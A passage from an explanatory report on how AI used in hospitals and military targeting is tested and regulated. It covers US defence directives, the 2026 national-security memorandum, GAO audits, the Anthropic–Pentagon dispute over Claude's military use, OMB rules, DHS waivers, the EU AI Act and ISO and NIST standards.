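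Small hospitals may not have the staff for any of this. An academic medical centre could do much of it for them, including analysing their stored records, designing the silent trial and running tests with simulated patients. It could also share what it has learned about a product's faults with every hospital that uses the product. But the centre would have to do the testing with each hospital's own data and nurses. Relying on a certificate based on the centre's patients would be the same mistake as relying on the developer's results.

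## What military rules require

In the United States, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, writes the rules for its own weapons, tests the weapons and decides whether the results are good enough. No agency like the FDA has to clear the identification aid before an army uses it. The department's main rule for weapons that use software to find or attack targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

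### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

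A specific group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. An officer who tells the battery to shoot down any aircraft of a certain model therefore hasn't selected a target in the directive's sense. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

The battery could fall into any of these classes, depending on how the army uses the aid. The last column shows whether three senior officials would have to approve it.

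| How the battery works | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The aid labels aircraft and the officer chooses each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The officer chooses one flight of enemy aircraft and the software times the shots | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The software selects and fires at missiles attacking a staffed base, and the officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The officer permits attacks on one type of aircraft and the software finds and fires at them | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
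| The software selects and fires, and the officer cannot stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The US directive provides a way to approve weapons that attack without anyone's approval at the time. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, although many people believe that US policy does. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the directive does not forbid developing or deploying such weapons.

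The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary doesn't define. Reviewers have to look for human judgment both in how an attack is planned and in how the weapon is used, which suggests that the judgment can come well before the weapon fires. For example, a commander might study an area, confirm that the only radars there belong to the enemy, and send a weapon that attacks any radar it finds there within the next hour.

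Whether that is enough depends on how well the commander understands the weapon. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), argues that exercising appropriate judgment requires a robust understanding of a system's operating limits, gained through development, testing and training. Evaluators can measure that understanding. For example, they could describe 20 situations to a commander, ask what the weapon will do in each, and compare the answers with what it does in a test. A commander who gets eight wrong doesn't understand the weapon well enough to exercise much judgment in deploying it.

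Officials sometimes promise more than the directive requires. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's syndicated copy of the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This describes the department's practice, which it could change without amending the directive.

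### What the tests have to cover

The directive's testing rules cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts and takes practicable countermeasures. Tests of the battery would therefore have to include jammed radar and faked transponder codes. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator.

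However, the directive sets no pass mark. It calls for testing "to a sufficient standard" given what an unintended attack could do. It defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible, because an air-defence battery must be able to fire to protect anyone. But the army could adopt a limit of one false "hostile" label in 1,000 aircraft or one in 100,000 and claim to comply either way. The directive makes a Pentagon office responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which would help if the thresholds were specific to each use.

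Testing continues after the first operational tests. Software changes must be tested to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. Systems with AI must be quick to reprogram, so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour.

These two demands can conflict. Suppose the aid starts labelling a new kind of business jet "hostile". Engineers might retrain it in two days, but the battery would need 18 months to collect 3,000 new tracks from its normal civilian traffic. Replaying old recordings would show whether the update had broken anything that worked before, but not how often the new version errs on aircraft it hasn't encountered. In the meantime, the army could have the officer disregard "hostile" labels on aircraft of that size unless a second radar supports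 them.

### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon that is not exempt before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

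| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the necessary capabilities | Demonstrations show that the system, screens, tactics and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the system under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in the surroundings, data and use |
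| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review also checks that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This is close to approving a use case instead of a product, and for an evaluator it is the directive's best feature.

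Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the process, seven years after the first version of the directive. When the group asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The department may have had few weapons that needed a review, or it may have kept the reviews secret.

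### How a system can avoid the review

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for the identification aid. As long as an officer chooses each target, no senior official has to review the battery, even if the officer accepts every label without checking it. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the decision or a minimum share of wrong labels that officers must catch. The officer with 40 seconds to decide and the analyst who gets a new target every 86 seconds both count as retaining control if the decision is formally theirs.

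Software that recommends targets might fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. If the army installs the software inside one battery's fire-control console, it is clearly part of a weapon. If it runs on a server at headquarters and sends labels to 20 batteries, a supplier could argue that it is only an information service. If that argument succeeded, the server version could cause wrong attacks at all 20 batteries while facing fewer of the directive's tests than the console version.

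There is also an exemption for some operator-supervised weapons that fire by themselves to defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. They may attack only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The reasoning is that missiles can arrive faster than a person can approve each shot, and people on site are at risk if the weapon doesn't fire. But the Patriot shoot-downs happened in this kind of defence, and the targets turned out to be crewed aircraft. The exemption depends on the intended target, so it doesn't protect a pilot whose aircraft the software mistakes for a missile.

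The remaining exemptions cover operator-supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming. The directive does not apply to cyber tools at all. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time and one of the two researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them.

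Programmes have to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A reviewer can challenge this document, but the programme that wants the exemption may well be the one that writes it. For the aid, the document should include the results of a planted-error test.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need." Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. A waiver lifts the senior review but leaves the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review in force.

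*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. That seems right, since the distinction between selecting a target and recommending one is clear enough to use. But the directive makes too much depend on that distinction. The Pentagon could close most of the gap without changing a definition by requiring a senior review of any system whose wrong recommendation could kill, unless tests show that operators catch most of its errors in the time available.

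### The 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also sets conditions under the headings of assurance and accountability.

Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard because an evaluator can test the aid with 40 tracks on the screen and again with 60, but cannot test every condition outside its limits. It would be more practical to test whether the aid detects when it is operating outside those limits.

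The same clause requires agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can switch off, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. Evaluators should welcome the limit on unannounced updates, but the need for approval could delay an urgent shutdown. If a supplier discovers a dangerous fault in the aid outside working hours, it will need someone in the government who can approve a shutdown immediately.

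The accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI use respects free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but it doesn't mention attacks on the wrong target. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls even the civil-liberties language "lip service".

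The memorandum required the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national-security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Common methods would let one service understand another's results, though each programme would still have to test with its own equipment and crews.

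The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have been public by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. An annual review makes sense because the technology changes so quickly, but a programme that takes five years to develop a weapon could face five versions of the rules, so it should record which version its tests were meant to satisfy.

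### Doctrine that expects more autonomy

While the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons, doctrine describes how commanders should use them. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. According to Bloomberg, which obtained the document, it says that in current systems "a human initiates actions" and envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

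The revision is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it does not supply them. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. It adds material on reducing civilian harm, and came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

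Moving an officer from starting an attack to monitoring one removes most of the time for checking. Suppose officers catch 90% of false "hostile" labels when they have 40 seconds to decide, but 40% when the battery fires by default after a five-second warning. With two false labels a year, the expected number of civilian aircraft fired on would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a year. The army should therefore treat a change from deciding to monitoring as a new use case and repeat the planted-error test, even if the software stays the same.

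Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent errors, for instance by checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check is a good use of software because it adds an independent source of information. The army could evaluate the check by planting out-of-date entries in a target list and counting how many it finds.

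### How far the Pentagon follows its own rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the Pentagon had 378 AI use cases as of February, ranging from automatic target recognition to AI agents. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one use case each.

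Most of the teams behind the 10 Pentagon AI use cases in the GAO's review had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said no requirements for their system matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. That last figure may be the least worrying of the three, because a hazard analysis is meant to find risks. It would be more useful to know whether the other four had looked for any.

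Ten cases selected from 378 can't show how common these problems are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the answers came from the people building the systems. Still, if the people running a programme don't know who will monitor its system, their test plan has a gap, because they can't be sure anyone will notice when conditions change.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose staff could help, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that period that working together could have eased. Military Times reports that, as of April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. The unfinished work affects weapons directly because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapon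 systems to be consistent with that plan.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for what.

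The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has also lost staff. It reports on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and under the directive it sets test standards and approves test plans for the programmes it oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere, but an independent tester is meant to repeat some of that work, because the services that run the other tests also want the weapon. With half the staff, the office can either examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each.

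Hegseth argues for speed because he considers falling behind rivals the greater danger. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he has since tried to shorten the approval of weapons against drones. His argument is strong when an enemy is already attacking and troops have no defence. It is weaker for the identification aid, because shooting down friendly aircraft also hastens defeat in the air war.

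### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but a Defense Department directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

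The lawyer first looks for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons. The general rules come next. They prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. For the identification aid, the question of aim is the difficult one, and the lawyer can't answer it without test results. A useful file would contain:

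- how often the aid labels civilian and friendly aircraft "hostile", with the upper confidence limit, for each type of aircraft and condition
- how often officers correct those labels in the time they will have
- what the aid does under jamming, under deception and outside its operating conditions
- the exact version of the software and the radar that the testers used.

The lawyer also needs the statement of intended use. An aid that is accurate over the open sea might be unlawful to rely on beside a busy airport, so the lawyer may approve the first use and prohibit the second.

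Legal review developed around weapons whose behaviour engineers could describe fully in advance. A rifle fires where the soldier points it, so the lawyer can review the rifle and leave the choice of target to the soldier's training. When software helps to choose the target, part of that choice moves into the product under review. The law sets no maximum error rate, so one reasonable comparison is with the same crew working without the aid. If crews misidentify one civilian aircraft in 2,000 using radio, transponder and flight plan, but one in 500 with the aid, a lawyer would struggle to justify adopting it.

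Learning systems make this harder because their behaviour can change after the review. If the supplier retrains the aid every month, a lawyer who approved the January version knows little for certain about the June one. A system that kept learning during use would be worse, since each battery could end up with its own unreviewed version. The simplest remedy is to freeze the software at the approved version and require a new review when an update changes the results by more than an agreed amount. The software would improve more slowly, but the army would know what it was using.

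It is unclear whether Article 36 covers recommendation software, because the protocol doesn't define "means or method of warfare". A narrow reading would exclude software that only displays labels, but it seems better to review such software because officers rely on those labels to decide whom to kill.

### British policy and the UN talks

British policy depends less on whether a system is a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI across the ministry's work, including decision aids. It requires teams to assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI. These rules would apply to a British version of the aid even if it ran on a separate server. For weapons that select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human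 involvement", which is as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Supporters of a ban, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, want binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a text, and a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Campaigners also want "meaningful human control" over attacks, a stronger standard than the American one. Under either standard, people would need test results to tell whether a particular battery complied.

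### Who decides what a model is fit for

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a developer can limit the military uses of its model. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. It believed that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of an operation.

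When Anthropic kept its limits in place, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public position. In April, an appeals court in Washington left in place a designation made under a separate law while it considered that case. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for any weapon.

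The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing. Crowell & Moring interprets the directive as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Both positions have merit, but neither settles whether a model is fit for a particular use. A model can perform badly at a lawful use. Anthropic's claim about reliability is a claim about evidence, and it could be true of one weapon and false of another. The developer knows more about how its model fails, while the army knows the radar, the crews and the enemy. An army that overrides a developer's warning should therefore have to produce its own test results for that use, and the developer should describe the failures it has found in enough detail for the army to test for them. If companies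 fear losing contracts for stating limits, they may withhold these warnings, and evaluators would lose one of their best sources of test cases.

The dispute also had little effect on the more common use, in which a model recommends targets to a person. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not prohibit this, and US Central Command reportedly used Claude this way in the campaign against Iran. Directive 3000.09 also exempts this use from senior review. For such systems, the planted-error test may be the only check on whether the person approving the targets can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

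## General AI laws, government rules and management standards

Some rules apply to AI in almost every field. A sepsis alert in a US veterans' hospital has to meet the White House budget office's rules for federal agencies, and one in a French hospital will have to meet the EU's AI Act. Both sets of rules add to those for medical devices, but neither covers the identification aid, because both exclude systems for national defence.

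### Seven minimum practices for US agencies

The federal rules come from a 2025 memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies inside the government. The memo is titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and is better known as M-25-21. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) describe it as binding guidance and note that it keeps much of a 2024 Biden administration memo, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI.

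The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, so the sepsis alert would normally qualify. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. In the memo, OMB also recognises the risk from AI that "silently declines to take an action", as the alert does when it misses a patient.

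| Practice | What the agency must do | Example for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks | A test on stored records, then a silent trial |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, possible harms, costs and dates for reassessment | A comparison with scoring patients by hand |
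| Monitoring | Look for changes in the system, its data and its context, with periodic human review where feasible | A monthly count of missed cases |
| Training | Train and assess operators periodically on the specific system | Practice on the alert's real mistakes |
| Human oversight | Arrange suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | A return to hand scoring when data stop arriving |
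| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review where appropriate | A family's right to ask for a doctor's examination |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment where appropriate, and use what they say | A button for reporting false alarms |

The impact assessment also needs comments from a reviewer who had no part in developing the system, though the reviewer can work for the same agency. The person who accepts the risk must sign the assessment. The signature is valuable because it identifies someone who had to see the reviewer's objections before agreeing to go ahead.

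The memo sets no sample size or minimum sensitivity (the share of true cases detected). One veterans' hospital could test the alert on 50 sepsis cases and another on 500, and both could say they had tested it. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model may query it and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. The agency should send the records without the diagnoses and score the results itself, because a supplier that had the correct answers could tune the model to them.

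Human oversight also takes staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture thinks cuts have made this oversight unsustainable there. An agency in that position can't count human review as a safeguard.

### Waivers, pilots and leaving the high-impact class

An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. However, its chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary of the reasons.

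A veterans' hospital might argue for a waiver because testing delays an alert that could save lives. With the invented numbers used earlier for a six-month evaluation, that argument holds only if the hospital is already more than about 83% sure that the alert works.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Suppose the hospital tries the alert on two of its 20 equally busy wards for six weeks. About 230 patients would pass through, and about 12 of them would develop sepsis. Twelve cases are too few to measure sensitivity, but a wrong output could still kill a patient. The hospital should finish the hazard analysis and the silent trial before the pilot starts, even though the memo may not require it.

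An agency can also decide that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The decision depends largely on how the agency interprets "principal basis". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted the term for recruitment in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally treats AI as not being a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. If officials merely approve the output, the use is high-impact.

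OPM's distinction is sensible, but an agency needs a planted-error test to determine which category a use belongs to. The distinction would also be a poor guide for the sepsis alert, because nurses review only the patients the alert flags.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every noncompliant use.

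A NASA spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not finished the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

Agencies removed some uses from the high-impact class instead. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about safety. The Department of Energy also reported waiving independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, but it classed that tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

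An agency may also report few high-impact uses because it hasn't looked hard enough. The Small Business Administration reported none, and its inspector general later called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that, as of January, the bureau had completed none of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses. By August, its parent, the Department of Justice, had still posted no update, and the FBI had 139 approved AI uses, compared with the 50 it had listed in January.

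Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes how the border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, which the earlier inventory had also listed as a pilot although it had been in operation since September 2024.

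Agencies write these inventories themselves, and a completed field shows only that the agency entered an answer. The inventories would be much more useful if agencies had to publish the number of test cases, the error rates and the version tested. The public has little other leverage, because the memo creates no rights for people outside the government.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own rules

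In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security revised its internal AI policy, Directive 139-08. According to MeriTalk, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, such as staff relying solely on AI output to arrest or search someone. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and cannot override laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

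Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* object that a waiver requires no independent review, requires no notice to the public or Congress, and has no expiry date. A department needs some way to handle an emergency that its rules didn't foresee, and a waiver with an expiry date would still provide one.

The limit on overriding government-wide policy makes a large practical difference. Suppose the Coast Guard wants to bring back its tool for spotting people in the water. If the tool were an ordinary civil system, it would still have to meet the practices in OMB's M-25-21, and any exception would need annual certification and a report to OMB. If it were part of a national security system, M-25-21 would not apply, but Directive 139-08 would. One official could then waive the department's own safeguards, although the June 2026 presidential memorandum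 on national-security AI would still apply.

### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act is a law that binds companies as well as public bodies. A system can become "high-risk" in two ways:

- **Product safety:** the AI is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.
- **Listed uses:** the AI has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as critical infrastructure, policing and access to essential services.

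The sepsis alert would be high-risk as a product, because it is probably a class IIb medical device that a notified body has to assess. If the hospital built the alert itself under the lighter rules for in-house devices, no notified body would be involved, so the alert might not be high-risk, even though patients would face the same danger. Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, which would include a program like the one tested on Copenhagen's dispatchers.

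A developer can take a listed use out of the class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does a preparatory task. It can't do so if the system profiles people. As in the US, the body that would have to do the extra work is the first to judge whether it is necessary.

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act to the extent that it is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a contractor. The identification aid is therefore outside the Act. If an airport bought the same software to track drones, that use would not be exempt, and the developer would have to check whether it was high-risk.

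### What developers and deployers must do

For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The developer must judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This supports setting the pass mark in advance, but the Act lets the developer choose it.

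Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to fool the model. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, so the hospital can compare it with the results of its silent trial.

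Article 26 covers deployers. The hospital would have to:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that the input data it controls suit the purpose
- monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if the system appears to present a risk
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

Keeping logs for six months may be too short for a missed sepsis case, since a family might complain a year later. The hospital should keep them for as long as it keeps the patient's records.

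Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a national authority. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and only for uses listed in Annex III. A public ambulance service would therefore have to do this assessment for a call-classification program, but a hospital would not have to do it for a sepsis alert that is high-risk only as a medical device.

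### The postponed dates and medical devices

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the August 2028 date applies to medical devices. It adds that the new dates won't move automatically if the technical standards are unfinished by then.

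The amending law eases AI requirements more for machinery than for medical devices. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to a sectoral approach, which makes machinery law the main source of requirements for its AI. For medical devices, the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which describes the political agreement reached in May. Until the Commission does so, the developer of the sepsis alert should plan to meet both the AI Act and medical device law.

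Systems already on the market when the duties start are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities face further requirements. According to Legal 500, this test applies to each type and model. A private hospital might therefore be able to buy a 2027 version of the alert in 2030 without the Act's high-risk duties applying. The rule also gives developers a reason to delay a major improvement that would bring an old product under the Act.

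In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic because they mainly delay its requirements. The criticism of the delay seems fair, since the duties in Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 remain largely the same. But for a sepsis alert, a careful developer or hospital would do most of what those articles require anyway. The burden is harder to justify where two laws require separate paperwork for the same test.

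Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's general knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. The stricter rule on competence and training for people overseeing high-risk systems is unchanged.

### Voluntary standards

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, describes the use and its context, measures the risks, and decides how to deal with them. The framework calls for performance tests in conditions similar to those of deployment and for a decision on whether to deploy. However, it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and NIST doesn't certify compliance with it.

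ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for the management system an organisation uses to develop or deploy AI. It requires a policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments, including how to document intended uses, foreseeable misuse, affected people, and possible benefits and harms. It can help a hospital write a better assessment, but the hospital cannot be certified against it because it sets no requirements.

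Harmonised standards have more legal weight in the EU. If a developer follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding part of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. They are still developing the rest, so developers don't yet have a harmonised standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust enough.

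| Instrument | Binding? | Who must act | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-21 | Yes, for US agencies, outside national security systems | The agency | Tests, impact assessment and monitoring | The agency's AI chief and internal reviewer, with reports to OMB |
| Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 | Yes, unless the AI chief grants a waiver | The department's staff and contractors | Records of testing and risk management | The department's own officials |
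| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and deployers | Risk file, test results, stated accuracy and logs | A notified body for many products, the developer itself for most listed uses, and national authorities |
| NIST framework | No | Any organisation that adopts it | Whatever the organisation chooses | Nobody, unless a customer asks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | The certified organisation | Policies, assessments and audit records | A certification body |
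| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | Any organisation that adopts it | A written impact assessment | Nobody, unless a customer asks |
| EU harmonised standards | No, but following them creates a presumption of compliance | Mainly developers | Depends on the standard | The same bodies as for the AI Act |

### What a certificate leaves out

Certifying an organisation's process does not show that a system is safe for a particular use. Suppose the sepsis alert's developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and 40 products. An auditor who examines the records of four products chosen at random has a 10% chance of including the alert. Even then, the auditor mainly checks that the developer set a pass mark, ran the test and recorded the result. The pass mark might be a sensitivity of 50%, or the test patients might all have come from one teaching hospital. The developer could follow its process and still sell an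 alert that misses half the sepsis cases at another hospital.

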